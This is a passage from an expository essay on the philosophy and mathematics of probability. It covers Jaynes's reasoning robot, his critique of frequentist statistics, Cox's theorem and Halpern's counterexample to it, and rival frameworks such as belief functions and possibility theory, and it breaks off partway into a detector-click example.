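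De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, combined exchangeability with the betting view. According to Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, exchangeability connected frequency to degree of belief, and only then could the personal view become a full interpretation of probability. The theorem requires a sequence that could continue indefinitely. If both balls are drawn from an urn holding one black and one white ball, the two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But a mixture of independent draws always gives some probability to two balls of the same colour, which this urn rules out. Exchangeability is also a judgement that can be wrong, as it would be for a player whose results repeat the pattern win, win, loss, loss, loss. The personal Bayesian has to judge whether order matters, whereas von Mises made randomness part of the definition of a collective.

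### The same information, the same probability

Keynes (1921) compared probability to distance. A place is three miles away only in relation to another place, and a statement is probable only in relation to some evidence. If new evidence makes a theory untenable, the theory is still probable relative to the old evidence, just as a traveller's destination is still three miles from his starting point after he arrives. The evidence a person has depends on his circumstances, but the relation between that evidence and a conclusion is a matter of logic and "not subject to human caprice".

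Ramsey replied that he couldn't perceive these logical relations and doubted that anyone else did. He said people agreed on the laws of probability but not on particular values, as if everyone knew geometry but nobody could tell whether a given object was round or square.

Jeffreys (1931) argued in *Scientific Inference* that people can disagree about a probability without its being a matter of opinion. His example is a man trying to catch a train. He is a quarter of a mile from the station, and he has five minutes left according to a church clock that has occasionally run three minutes slow. An astronomer who vouches for the clock makes him more confident, while a crowded bus heading for the station makes him fear a queue for tickets. Three people with the same facts may still judge his chances differently. But people also disagree about Euclid's proofs, and nobody concludes that geometry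 is a matter of opinion. Jeffreys held that a proposition has only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns another is "simply wrong". The comparison would be stronger if there were an agreed procedure for checking a probability, as there is for checking a proof.

Keynes believed that some probabilities can't be compared at all. Jeffreys assumed that any two can be, which let him put them on a scale from 0 to 1. If one of m equally probable statements is true, the probability that it is among any t of them is t/m, and every other probability falls between such fractions. In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1948) noted that Keynes later withdrew his view. Jeffreys also denied being Keynes's follower, since his own first papers with Wrinch came out before Keynes's book. He attributed the resemblance between their work to lectures by the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson that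 Keynes and Wrinch had both attended.

Jeffreys thought science could not do without probabilities for hypotheses. Suppose a physicist times a falling body at ten instants and the results fit the usual formula, s = a + ut + ½gt². Adding any function that is zero at those ten instants gives a law that fits just as well but can predict something different for an eleventh. Deductive logic can't choose among the infinitely many such laws. The physicist picks the simplest, and Jeffreys held that he does so because it is the most likely to predict correctly. Jeffreys complained that statisticians who refuse to speak of the probability of a hypothesis can't say precisely what they mean when they decide between hypotheses. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Jeffreys, Harold* credits him with going further than Savage and others by developing working techniques for handling data.

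### A policeman and a jeweller's shop

Following Jeffreys, Jaynes wanted a logic for reasoning from incomplete information. *Probability Theory*, a draft of his book (Jaynes, 1996), begins with a policeman on a dark street who hears a burglar alarm and sees a jeweller's shop with a broken window. A man in a mask crawls out with a bag full of jewellery. The policeman at once concludes that the man is a thief, though this doesn't follow from the evidence. The man might own the shop. He could have been walking home from a masquerade party without his key, seen a passing lorry throw a stone through the window, and gone in to protect his stock.

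Jaynes classified such inferences using the work of the mathematician George Pólya, who had studied how mathematicians guess at results before proving them. The first two rows of the table below show ordinary deductions, and the others show what Jaynes called weak syllogisms.

| What is known | What someone learns | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| If A is true, B is true | A is true | B is true |
| If A is true, B is true | B is false | A is false |
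| If A is true, B is true | B is true | A becomes more plausible |
| If A is true, B is true | A is false | B becomes less plausible |
| If A is true, B becomes more plausible | B is true | A becomes more plausible |

Clouds at 9.45 make rain by 10 o'clock more plausible without proving it. The rain does not cause the clouds that came before it, and Jaynes insisted that an inference can run in the opposite direction to causation.

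Bayes' theorem makes the weak syllogisms quantitative. If A implies B, then P(B | A) = 1 and the theorem reduces to P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B). If A is rain, with probability 0.3, and B is clouds, with probability 0.6, then seeing clouds raises the probability of rain to 0.5. In a place with the same probability of rain but a 0.95 probability of clouds, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain only to 0.32. The less probable B was beforehand, the more observing it raises the probability of A.

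The policeman uses the weakest form of reasoning, in the last row, yet he is nearly certain. Suppose a burglar enters a given shop on one night in 1,000, and one burglary in ten looks like this to a passer-by. Burglars then create such a scene on one night in 10,000. If innocent owners do so on one night in 100 million, theft is 10,000 times as probable as innocence. Jaynes pointed out that this certainty comes from experience. Policemen would learn to ignore such scenes if they saw them every night and the man always turned out to be innocent. If innocent owners created such a scene on one night in 100, the odds would be 100 to 1 in the man's favour.

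### The robot and its desiderata

Real people reason inconsistently, and Jaynes didn't want to argue about psychology, so he imagined a robot and asked what rules it should follow to reason sensibly from incomplete information. The robot considers only statements that are definitely true or false, even if nobody can find out which. This excludes "Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality" but allows "Beethoven and Berlioz never met," which Jaynes believed because Berlioz's memoirs mention no meeting, although their lives overlapped by 24 years. The robot is meant for questions such as whether Napoleon ever lived, to which von Mises had refused to apply probability.

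Jaynes called his requirements *desiderata*, because they describe desirable goals and don't assert that anything is true:

1. The robot represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers. A greater number means greater plausibility, and a tiny change in plausibility means a tiny change in the number.
2. Its reasoning agrees in direction with common sense. For instance, if new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, then "A and B" can't become less plausible, and "not A" must.
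3. It reasons consistently, in three respects:
   - (a) If it can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way gives the same result.
   - (b) It uses all the relevant evidence it has and never ignores some of it arbitrarily.
   - (c) It represents equal states of knowledge by equal plausibilities.

In his version of Cox's argument, Jaynes held that the robot can meet these requirements only by combining plausibilities according to the ordinary rules of probability.

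Jaynes and de Finetti differ over requirement 3(c). Suppose an urn holds ten balls of the same size and weight, numbered 1 to 10, and balls 4, 6 and 7 are black. The robot has no information that distinguishes one number from another, so swapping any two labels leaves it in the same state of knowledge. By 3(c), it must then give each ball the same probability, 1/10, so the probability of drawing a black ball is 3/10. For de Finetti, someone with a hunch that ball 4 will be drawn may give it 1/2, as long as his other probabilities are consistent with that. Jaynes would call the 1/2 a mistake unless the person knows something about ball 4 that the robot doesn't. In that case, the two probabilities don't conflict, because they are based on different information.

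Jaynes therefore accepted that a probability is subjective in the sense that it describes a state of knowledge, so no physical experiment can measure it. He denied that it depends on anyone's personality, because everybody who has the same information and follows the desiderata reaches the same number. This is convincing in a problem like the urn, but scientists rarely have such symmetrical information, so the objective view also needs rules for turning less symmetrical information into a number.

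### Probabilities about the case at hand

Because a probability depends on information, Jaynes wrote the information into every formula. With I for everything known before the data, Bayes' theorem becomes

P(H | D, I) = P(H | I) × P(D | H, I) / P(D | I)

The prior P(H | I) is thus conditional on I, as every probability is conditional on some information. If one doctor knows only that Mr X is a man and another knows that he smokes, they can give him different probabilities and both be right. Two people who disagree can compare what they put into I. Jaynes also left probabilities undefined when the conditions contradict each other. He found that a computer program given a hidden contradiction would crash, and he used such crashes to detect mistakes in setting up a problem.

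Jaynes, in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), argued that scientists almost always care about the specific case they are studying. Suppose a detector clicks 10 times a minute on average, and someone has recorded 30 clicks in two minutes but not how many came in the first. From the average alone, one would expect about 10 in the first minute, give or take 3.2. Given the total, the best estimate is 15, give or take 2.7, and the average no longer matters. Jaynes called reasoning from 30 back to 15 incomprehensible to anyone who interprets probabilities as long-run frequencies or as physical causes. This is an overstatement, at least for frequencies, because a frequentist can calculate the same answer by considering all two-minute stretches with 30 clicks, in which the first minute contains 15 on average.

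### His charges against orthodox statistics

Jaynes's first objection to frequentist statistics, which he called orthodox, is that it does not assign probabilities to hypotheses. He considered these probabilities "the fundamental, necessary ingredient in all inference". Frequentists judge a method by its long-run performance. Jaynes called this a lesser problem, because a method can be excellent on average and poor for the data a scientist actually has. A method may even achieve a good average by doing better on some data sets at the expense of others. Neyman would have answered that the average is what a scientist can guarantee without a prior.

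Jaynes also argued that orthodox methods can't take account of prior information. He complained that scientists who test food additives assume that harm is proportional to dose. The body breaks down most substances at some rate, he argued, so there must be a dose below which they do no harm, and feeding animals a thousand times the normal dose of a sweetener won't reveal it. His claim about thresholds is too sweeping, since regulators commonly assume that chemicals that damage DNA have none. A frequentist could also put a threshold into the model, so the example shows that background knowledge matters but not that only Bayesians can use it. Frequentists have more trouble using knowledge that makes a hypothesis somewhat plausible without settling whether it is true.

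Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, the published book, adds that frequentists have no technical means to eliminate *nuisance parameters*, which are unknown quantities that affect the data but aren't the ones in question. Suppose a detector gives 6 clicks in a minute, and a physicist wants to know whether a radioactive source is present. A source would add 4 clicks a minute on average, but the background radiation might be 2 a minute or 6. Taking all four combinations as equally probable beforehand, the probabilities of exactly 6 clicks are these:

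| Background | No source | Source present |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a minute | 0.012 | 0.161 |
| 6 a minute | 0.161 | 0.063 |
| Sum | 0.173 | 0.224 |

The probability of a source is 0.224 / (0.173 + 0.224), or about 0.56. The background no longer appears because the physicist summed over its possible values, and the same step works for any nuisance parameter. Frequentists have methods for particular problems, the best known being the t-test, which compares averages when the spread of the measurements is unknown. But they have no single method that always works, and comparing two groups whose spreads differ by an unknown amount has troubled them for decades. So Jaynes could fairly say that frequentists have no general way to eliminate nuisance parameters, but not that they have "no technical means" of doing so. The general Bayesian method requires a prior for the background.

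Jaynes's last complaint was about ad hoc devices. He wrote that frequentists choose by intuition which *statistic* to calculate, then invent tools such as confidence intervals and significance tests that aren't part of probability theory. For some problems, a short summary called a *sufficient statistic* keeps all the information in the data about the parameter, as the number of heads does for a coin. Where none exists, any single statistic loses information. Jaynes thought Cox's theorems guarantee that such devices give absurd results in extreme cases. He compared the situation to a country where the authorities allow arithmetic only for fingers and toes, and invent separate rules for counting apples and dollars. The complaint is unfair to Neyman and Pearson, who derived their tests from a stated aim, the greatest power for a given type I error rate. It applies better to Fisher's tests,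 in which the experimenter has to decide which results count as extreme.

### Where neither approach applies

Jaynes conceded in his preface that neither the Bayesian nor the frequentist approach is universally applicable. He thought frequentist methods were useful in simple, idealised problems, where a scientist can repeat an experiment independently and has no relevant prior information. Bayesian methods need a well-developed problem, with a model, a list of hypotheses, and prior probabilities for them. Most scientific problems begin in an exploratory phase that has none of these, and some never leave it. For that phase, Jaynes recommended maximum entropy, his rule of choosing the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what is known. He also admitted that a Bayesian model is speculative, and that a false one will probably make the inferences worse.

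A related weakness is that the robot can't think of hypotheses. When a critic raised this, Jaynes answered that it was like blaming a computer for not pushing its own button. But the probability of 0.79 that the tea-taster has the ability assumed that she either had it or was guessing. If she could see into the kitchen, both hypotheses were wrong, and the calculation would never have revealed it. Jaynes made much the same point when he wrote that no amount of analysing coin tosses with a chance model could have led anyone to Newton's mechanics.

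### The quarrel with de Finetti over infinite sets

Jaynes long believed that he and de Finetti were close allies, but he came to see that their agreement was only loosely philosophical. To his surprise, he agreed with Kolmogorov on nearly all technical matters. The dispute with de Finetti concerned infinite sets of events. In Kolmogorov's full system, the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti accepted this rule only for finitely many events, so he could allow a whole number to be picked at random from all whole numbers, with each number having probability 0 even though the total probability is 1.

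Suppose two people each pick a number in this way. Whatever the first person's number turns out to be, only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to it, so once it is known, the second person's number is larger with probability 1. Yet before either number is known, the two people are in the same position, so neither is more likely to have the larger one. Mathematicians call such a mismatch between a probability and all the conditional probabilities under it *nonconglomerability*. Jaynes blamed this and similar paradoxes on de Finetti's treatment of infinite sets, which he called a Pandora's box.

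Jaynes's own policy was to calculate only with finite sets and then see what happens as they grow. If both players pick from 1 to N, a first number m leaves the second a chance of (N − m)/N of being larger. That chance is close to 1 when m is small and 0 when m = N, and it averages just under 1/2, so no paradox arises at any N. The policy also deals with Hájek's example, in which the share of even numbers depends on the order of the list. Jaynes held that the probability that a whole number is even has no value until someone specifies how the finite sets grow. De Finetti had a reason for his position, since his betting argument uses only finitely many tickets, but Jaynes's policy gives up little that scientists need.

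The policy is also useful when Bayesians want a prior that is uniform over an unlimited range, as they often do. A chemist who weighs a sample at 70 grams, give or take 1, would start with a finite range, say 0 to 200 grams, and then widen it to 2,000. Her posterior stays at 70, give or take 1, so she can ignore the upper limit. If it kept changing as the range grew, she would have to choose an upper limit before she could get an answer.

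## Cox's theorem: whether consistent reasoning must follow the rules of probability

Kolmogorov took the rules of probability as axioms, and de Finetti derived them by requiring that a person's bets never guarantee a loss. Cox tried to derive them from logic alone, without frequencies or money. He assumed that plausibility can be measured on a numerical scale and required that different ways of working out the same plausibility agree. He concluded that every such scale is the ordinary probability scale with its numbers relabelled. If so, anyone who assigns numbers to beliefs but breaks the rules of probability will sometimes contradict themselves. Jaynes built his book on this result, and people still state it strongly. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) calls the probability calculus the "unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths", given certain natural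 assumptions. How far Cox's conclusion holds depends on those assumptions, some of which he and Jaynes did not spell out.

### The plausibility of two things together

(A | C) stands for the plausibility of A given information C. At this stage it is only a number that gets larger as A becomes more plausible. The robot needs a way to work out the plausibility of "A and B", and the separate plausibilities of A and B aren't enough to determine it. A stranger could plausibly have blue eyes, black hair, or both. She could also plausibly have a blue left eye or a brown right eye, but hardly anyone has both.

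So the robot takes two steps. It asks how plausible B is, and then how plausible A is once it accepts B. Jaynes considered eleven candidate formulas and kept only this one and its mirror image, with A and B swapped. With x = (B | C) and y = (A | B and C), it gives

(A and B | C) = F(x, y)

for some function F. Jaynes also required F to be continuous and strictly increasing. If B becomes more plausible and y stays the same, "A and B" must become more plausible too, unless A is impossible given B.

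### Regrouping three statements

Suppose the robot wants the plausibility that it rains, the match is cancelled and the club refunds the tickets. Let x be the plausibility of rain, y that of cancellation given rain, and z that of a refund given both. The robot can combine rain and cancellation into one statement, with plausibility F(x, y), and then add the refund. Or it can treat "cancelled and refunded" as one statement, with plausibility F(y, z) given rain, and combine that with the rain. Both routes must lead to the same number, so

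F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation. Taking averages fails it. With x = 0.8, y = 0.4 and z = 0.2, averaging gives 0.4 by one route and 0.55 by the other. Multiplication passes, and Cox showed that every acceptable F is multiplication in disguise. He assumed that F is smooth and differentiated both sides. The ratio of F's slope in y to its slope in x then has to take the form rH(x)/H(y), where r is a constant and H some function. Integrating gives w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y)^r for a rescaling function w, and putting this back into the equation forces r to be 1. So

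w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y)

The Hungarian mathematician János Aczél later proved this without assuming smoothness, which took him eleven pages.

F may not look like multiplication on its original scale. A robot that stored plausibilities as odds, with 3 standing for a probability of 3/4, would use F(x, y) = xy / (1 + x + y). This rule satisfies the associativity equation and becomes multiplication when the robot converts its odds to probabilities.

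The product form also fixes the ends of the scale. If A is certain, "A and B" is as plausible as B, so w(A) × w(B) = w(B) whatever B is, and certainty must have w = 1. Similar reasoning shows that impossibility has w = 0, or w = infinity on an equivalent scale that runs upwards from 1.

### Negation

Cox also assumed that the plausibility of A determines the plausibility of "not A", through a decreasing function S. Denying a statement twice gives the statement back, so S(S(x)) must equal x. The rule S(x) = 1 − x² fails this test, because it takes 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.44.

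S must also agree with the product rule. Suppose A and B can't both be false, and let x and y now be their values on the w scale. The robot can work out "A and B" by starting from A or by starting from B. Setting the two results equal gives

x S(S(y)/x) = y S(S(x)/y)

The only solutions are S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m), where m is any positive number. If m is 2, a statement with w = 0.6 has a denial with w = 0.8, and the squares, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1. In general it is the m-th powers that add up to 1. Jaynes therefore defined p as w^m, which gives the familiar rules:

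p(A and B | C) = p(B | C) × p(A | B and C)

p(A | C) + p(not A | C) = 1

Since "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)", the rules for "and" and "not" cover every statement built with "and", "or" and "not". Four starting statements yield 65,536 logically different compounds, and the probabilities of all of them follow from the probabilities of the 16 ways the four can be true or false.

### What the theorem leaves open

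Jaynes compared p to the Kelvin temperature scale. Other scales would work, but the laws take their simplest form on this one. The hard part is deriving the product rule, and some restatements skip it. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) lists the product rule among the "intuitive requirements" and then derives Bayes' theorem from it in one line of algebra, so it assumes what Cox set out to prove.

Jaynes pointed out that he had proved only that different rules would break one of his requirements, not that his own rules were consistent. He left the consistency of probability theory as an open question because of Kurt Gödel's result that a mathematical system can't prove its own consistency. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, settle it with an example. The uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 satisfies all the rules, so they are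 consistent if ordinary mathematics is.

The theorem also doesn't determine a prior. A prior of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/100 on the tea-taster's ability would obey Cox's rules. In *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025) distinguish the calculation problem of getting one probability from others from the measurement problem of getting the first one. They credit Cox and Kolmogorov with solving only the calculation problem. Jaynes acknowledged that he needed another requirement, 3(c), to assign a probability of 1/10 to each ball in his urn.

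The theorem also doesn't establish how a person should revise beliefs after learning something new. It relates p(A | C) to p(A | B and C), and Jaynes's robot could calculate both before finding out whether B is true. Jaynes closed this gap by defining the robot's probabilities as conditional on everything it knows. A person still has to identify what she has learnt. Suppose a game-show contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the car is and never reveals it, opens door 3 to show a goat. Conditioning on "the car isn't behind door 3" gives door 1 a probability of 1/2, but she has learnt that the host opened door 3, and conditioning on that gives 1/3.

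A frequentist can accept all of this, because he doesn't grade hypotheses by plausibility and so the theorem doesn't apply to his methods. It does apply to people who treat a p-value as a grade of plausibility. After 59 heads in 100 tosses, the usual two-sided p-value for "the coin is fair" is about 0.09, while the p-value for "the coin doesn't favour heads" is 0.044. But a fair coin doesn't favour heads, so "the coin is fair" can't be the more plausible hypothesis, as the p-values would imply. To argue against the frequentist himself, Jaynes needed his separate claim that science has to grade hypotheses by plausibility.

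### Halpern's twelve points

The derivation has a gap. Cox and Jaynes needed the associativity equation to hold for all values of x, y and z. The robot must get the same answer for "rain, cancellation and refund" however it groups them, but this gives the equation only for combinations of values that occur among statements in its world. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (1999) showed that the difference matters by constructing a small world in which exactly one of twelve possibilities is true.

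He gave each of the twelve possibilities a weight and arranged them in four groups of three. Plausibilities are ratios of weights, as in ordinary probability, except that when all three members of the last group are still possible, he moved a tiny amount δ of weight from the group's first member to its second. The table leaves out large factors that keep the groups from interfering with one another.

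| Weights in the group | x: one of the first two, given the group | y: the first, given the first two | F(x, y): the first, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

The associativity equation fails for the values 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. Grouping the first two gives F(5/19, 3/5), which is (3 − δ)/19 by the last row. Grouping the last two gives F(11/19, 3/11), which is 3/19 by the third row. So these plausibilities aren't a rescaled version of any probabilities, even though F is smooth and increasing and S(x) is 1 − x. The robot never contradicts itself, because no three statements in its world have the plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in succession.

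The example gives little reason to adopt an alternative to probability, since Halpern's numbers differ from true probabilities by no more than δ, which he can make as small as he likes. But it refutes the theorem as people usually state it. *The Cox Theorem* (2006) calls Cox's step to full associativity a logical mistake. This is a little harsh, because Cox's 1946 paper openly assumes the equation for all values, as Paul Snow pointed out and Halpern accepted in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. Halpern thought this made matters worse, because full associativity plus smoothness already amounts to multiplication, and only a small part of full associativity follows from consistency.

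### Filling the gaps

The British mathematician Jeff Paris had given a rigorous proof in 1994. He added a density assumption, that for any three values between 0 and 1 there are nested statements whose plausibilities are arbitrarily close to those values. Continuity then extends the associativity equation to all values. No finite world can satisfy this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover cases as simple as a throw of two dice.

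Halpern's robot would need a different F if it also had to reason about a raffle with 1,045 equally plausible tickets. Of these, 605 are blue, 275 of the blue ones are striped, and 165 of the blue striped ones have a star. The three successive plausibilities are 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. A blue striped ticket has plausibility 275/1,045 = 5/19, and one that also has a star has plausibility 165/1,045 = 3/19, so F(5/19, 3/5) must be 3/19. But the twelve points require it to be (3 − δ)/19.

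Halpern proves that if the same F and S apply to a whole family of problems, and the family is rich enough to satisfy the density assumption, the plausibilities are rescaled probabilities, even if each problem is finite. He still finds the assumption unnatural, since it excludes anyone who grades beliefs on a scale with finitely many steps. Kevin Van Horn, in a 2003 guide to the theorem, replied that a theory of reasoning should be universal, so its scale can't have gaps. His reply seems right for Jaynes's purposes, since Jaynes wanted a robot that could handle every problem. Halpern's version also fits Jaynes's policy of calculating only with finite sets, but it doesn't require a person with one small problem to use probabilities.

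Terenin and Draper replace density with an axiom about repetition. They assume that we can imagine a second copy of any situation, and that F also gives the plausibility that A happens in one copy and B in the other. Three copies of Halpern's world then serve the same purpose as the raffle. Adding copies also fills the scale, because the plausibility that A happens in every copy shrinks towards zero. Terenin and Draper remark that it is odd for repeated events, which are central to the frequentist view, to repair the Bayesian theorem. The copies must be unconnected, so the axiom assumes a notion of independence that a sceptic might want explained. Another of their axioms, about how plausibilities behave in infinite sequences of growing events, yields Kolmogorov's rule for infinite sums, which neither Cox nor de Finetti obtained.

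Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, drops F, S and even the assumption that plausibilities are numbers. He asks that a logic of plausibility keep four features of ordinary logic:

- Logically equivalent statements have equal plausibility, given equivalent information.
- Defining a new symbol doesn't affect the plausibility of statements that don't use it.
- Information that shares no symbols with a statement or with what is already known doesn't affect that statement's plausibility.
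- If A implies B but B doesn't imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

These requirements lead to probability theory on finite sets and determine its numerical values. A statement's probability is the share of the remaining true-or-false combinations in which it holds, so Laplace's ratio of favourable to possible cases becomes a theorem. If someone knows only that at least one of A and B is true, three combinations remain, and A is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3.

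Under the third requirement, if nothing in the premises links one toss of a coin to another, 100 heads in a row leave the probability of heads on the next toss at 1/2. De Finetti introduced exchangeability to avoid this failure to learn. Van Horn's robot can learn only if its premises include extra statements that connect the tosses, and somebody has to choose those statements. Readers of *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn's summary of his result, also questioned the fourth requirement, which gives every logically possible world a probability above zero. Van Horn replies there that a person whose information doesn't rule out a world has no basis for giving it zero.

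### What a bookmaker would catch

The betting argument deals with Halpern's example without a raffle or any copies. Take the last group of three and treat its plausibilities as prices for £1 tickets. The robot prices the first member at (3 − δ)/19, the third at 14/19, and the first given that one of the first two is true at 3/5. A bookmaker sells the robot the conditional ticket for £0.60, which pays £1 if the first member is true and is refunded if the third is true. She buys from the robot a £1 ticket on the first member and a £0.60 ticket on the third. These two tickets pay her whatever she owes on the conditional ticket, and they cost her δ/19 of a pound less than she received for it, so the robot is certain to lose that amount.

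*Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) uses ticket prices in this way to derive the range from 0 to 1, the sum rule and the product rule. It presents them as good advice that a gambler is free to ignore. The argument needs no continuity, density or function F, and it works for two dice as well as for an infinite world. But it does need money, an opponent and somebody to settle the bets. If the records are gone, nobody can settle a bet on whether an ancient king existed, but Cox's robot can still reason about the question. Neither argument relies on the other's doubtful steps, so together they support the rules better than either does alone. Both assume, however, that a single number, whether a price or a plausibility, can represent a person's opinion.

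### Whether one number is enough

Jaynes said that representing plausibilities by real numbers was "practically forced on us", because a robot has to store each plausibility as some physical quantity, such as a voltage. This is a weak reason, since a robot could store two voltages for each plausibility. Halpern notes that using real numbers also assumes that any two beliefs can be compared in plausibility, which Keynes had denied.

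*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) shows how easily one can assume, without noticing, that plausibilities are numbers. Some legal scholars hold that jurors ask which side's story explains the evidence better, without calculating probabilities. The paper uses Cox's theorem to argue that any coherent way of doing this maps onto probability. But a juror who judges only that one story is better hasn't assigned a number to either, so the theorem doesn't yet apply to her.

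The best-known case against representing plausibility by a single number involves two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour, and the other holds an unknown mixture. Jaynes's robot gives red a probability of 1/2 for both urns. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. They act as if red had a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn when they bet on red, and as if black did when they bet on black.

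Supporters of imprecise probability describe such a person with a range of probabilities or a set of probability functions. Each function in the set obeys Cox's rules, and supporters therefore reject only the demand to choose one. A Bayesian replies that the robot's two states of knowledge do differ, because they respond differently to evidence. If the robot draws a red ball from each urn and puts it back, its probability of drawing red next stays at 1/2 for the known urn. For the other urn it rises to 0.67, if the robot initially thought all mixtures equally probable. This is a good answer if the robot has grounds for that distribution over mixtures, but supporters of imprecise probability say it has none.

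Belief functions, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, do without Cox's function S. Suppose a witness says that a stone broke a window, and there is a 0.8 chance that he is reliable. If he isn't, his report is no evidence either way. Shafer's theory gives "a stone broke it" a belief of 0.8 and its denial a belief of 0, with 0.2 left uncommitted. Before the witness spoke, both beliefs were 0. The denial has a belief of 0 before and after his report, while the belief in the statement rises from 0 to 0.8, so no function S can determine the belief in a statement from the belief in its denial.

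In possibility theory, the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of their two possibilities, not their sum. If an engineer rates the possible causes of a fault as 1 for the pump, 0.7 for the valve and 0.2 for the sensor, then "the valve or the sensor" has possibility 0.7. The *necessity* of the pump is 1 minus the possibility of the other causes, or 0.3, and the pump's probability lies between 0.3 and 1. Jah (2026), in *The Geometry of Knowing*, works out the conditions under which such bounds converge to an ordinary probability as evidence accumulates.

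One version of possibility theory also replaces multiplication with the minimum, F(x, y) = min(x, y). This rule passes the regrouping test because the smallest of three numbers is the same however they are grouped. In 1990 the French computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade used it to build plausibilities that aren't rescaled probabilities. Only the requirement that F be smooth or strictly increasing excludes it. Suppose cancellation given rain has plausibility 0.3, and the plausibility of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the minimum rule, the plausibility of "rain and cancellation" stays at 0.3. Jaynes would call that a violation of common sense, and he would be right about someone with fine-grained opinions. But the minimum is a natural rule for someone who sorts risks only into low, medium and high, since those categories can't be multiplied.

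Jah also tested two satellite-tracking programs, one based on probability and one on possibility, in a two-day scenario with a manoeuvre and a deliberate measurement error. Both ended with an error of about one metre. The possibility-based program warned earlier that something was wrong, while the other program's error reached kilometres along the way without any lasting warning. This is only one scenario, and a Bayesian could have included the possibility of a manoeuvre in the model. But it shows why people want a second number. They want a signal that the list of hypotheses may be incomplete, which Jaynes's robot can't produce by itself.

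A commenter on Van Horn's website, Bayesium, said that Jaynes's reading of Cox fails where it represents plausibility with a single number. Van Horn replied that his 2017 theorem derives the use of a single number. In his system, the first number would determine any second number, so the second would add nothing. Anyone who wants to use ranges instead must therefore reject one of his four requirements. This makes the disagreement more precise, but it doesn't show that people who use ranges are inconsistent.

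### Which logic probability extends

The theorem assumes that every statement is either true or false. The philosopher Mark Colyvan has pointed out that it can fail in logics without this assumption, such as *intuitionistic* logic, where "A or not A" is accepted only once there is a proof of A or of not A. Jaynes accepted the restriction, and it makes little difference to most scientists.

Quantum physics is the serious exception, because its statements about measurements don't obey the usual law that "A and (B or C)" means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)". Grillo (2026), in *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, works out the logic of statements about repeated experiments when that law fails, as groundwork for a theory like Cox's. Surace (2026), in *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, keeps ordinary logic and requires the values of statements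 to stay consistent when a small set of statements becomes part of a larger one, but doesn't assume that those values lie between 0 and 1. The sum rule still follows, up to a change of scale, but the values can be negative or even complex, as physicists allow in some quantum calculations. Ordinary probabilities are the special case in which the values remain valid when restricted to any smaller set of statements. So the sum rule doesn't depend on reading the numbers as degrees of belief, and the range from 0 to 1 needs a separate assumption.

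David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, raised an objection closer to everyday science in his essay *Probability theory does not extend logic*. Cox's theorem extends *propositional* logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Scientific laws need *predicate* logic, which can also express "for all" and "there is". Jaynes dismissed predicate logic as a set of abbreviations for plain English.

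For a finite world he was nearly right. "All ten ravens are black" is ten statements joined by "and", and a robot can spread its probabilities over the 1,024 ways in which each of ten ravens can be black or not. A problem arises when the number of ravens has no limit. Suppose the robot starts with all proportions of black ravens equally probable and then sees 1,000 ravens, all black. It gives a probability of about 0.5 to the next 1,000 all being black, 0.001 to the next million, and 0 in the limit to every raven being black. The limit would still be 0 after a billion black ravens. Jaynes's policy of taking limits of finite sets gives this answer without any paradox, but it means the robot can never come to believe a general law. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty in his logical theory of probability. Jeffreys avoided it by giving a simple law a positive prior probability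 of its own. Cox's rules permit that but don't determine how large the probability should be.

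## Whether chance exists in nature or only in our information

Cox's theorem gives rules for combining probabilities but leaves open whether some probabilities are also physical facts, as the probability of about 0.0004 that a radium atom decays within a year appears to be. Jaynes denied that any are. He thought that people who believe in physical probabilities mistake their own state of mind for a feature of the world, which he called the *mind projection fallacy*. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), he compared it to a film projector, which makes marks on a small strip of film look like real objects moving across a large screen.

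The fallacy has two forms. In one, people mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature. Jaynes's examples range from the belief in gods who control the weather to the statistician who calls measurements "random", as if randomness were a property like mass. In the other, people assume that what they don't know is undetermined in nature. A physicist can't predict when a radium atom will decay, for instance, and concludes that nothing determines it. Jaynes objected that "no experiment could possibly demonstrate that no cause exists". He argued that physicists can report only that they haven't found one, and complained that they had stopped looking.

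### Counting clicks forwards and backwards

Jaynes also thought it was a mistake to interpret every conditional probability as one event physically influencing another. His counterexample is the detector whose average rate became irrelevant once the two-minute total was known. The reason can be seen with smaller numbers, such as an average of 2 clicks a minute.

Suppose the detector clicks once in the first minute, and someone wants to predict the second minute. If they know the rate, the probability of exactly 3 clicks in the second minute is 0.180, regardless of how many clicks came in the first.

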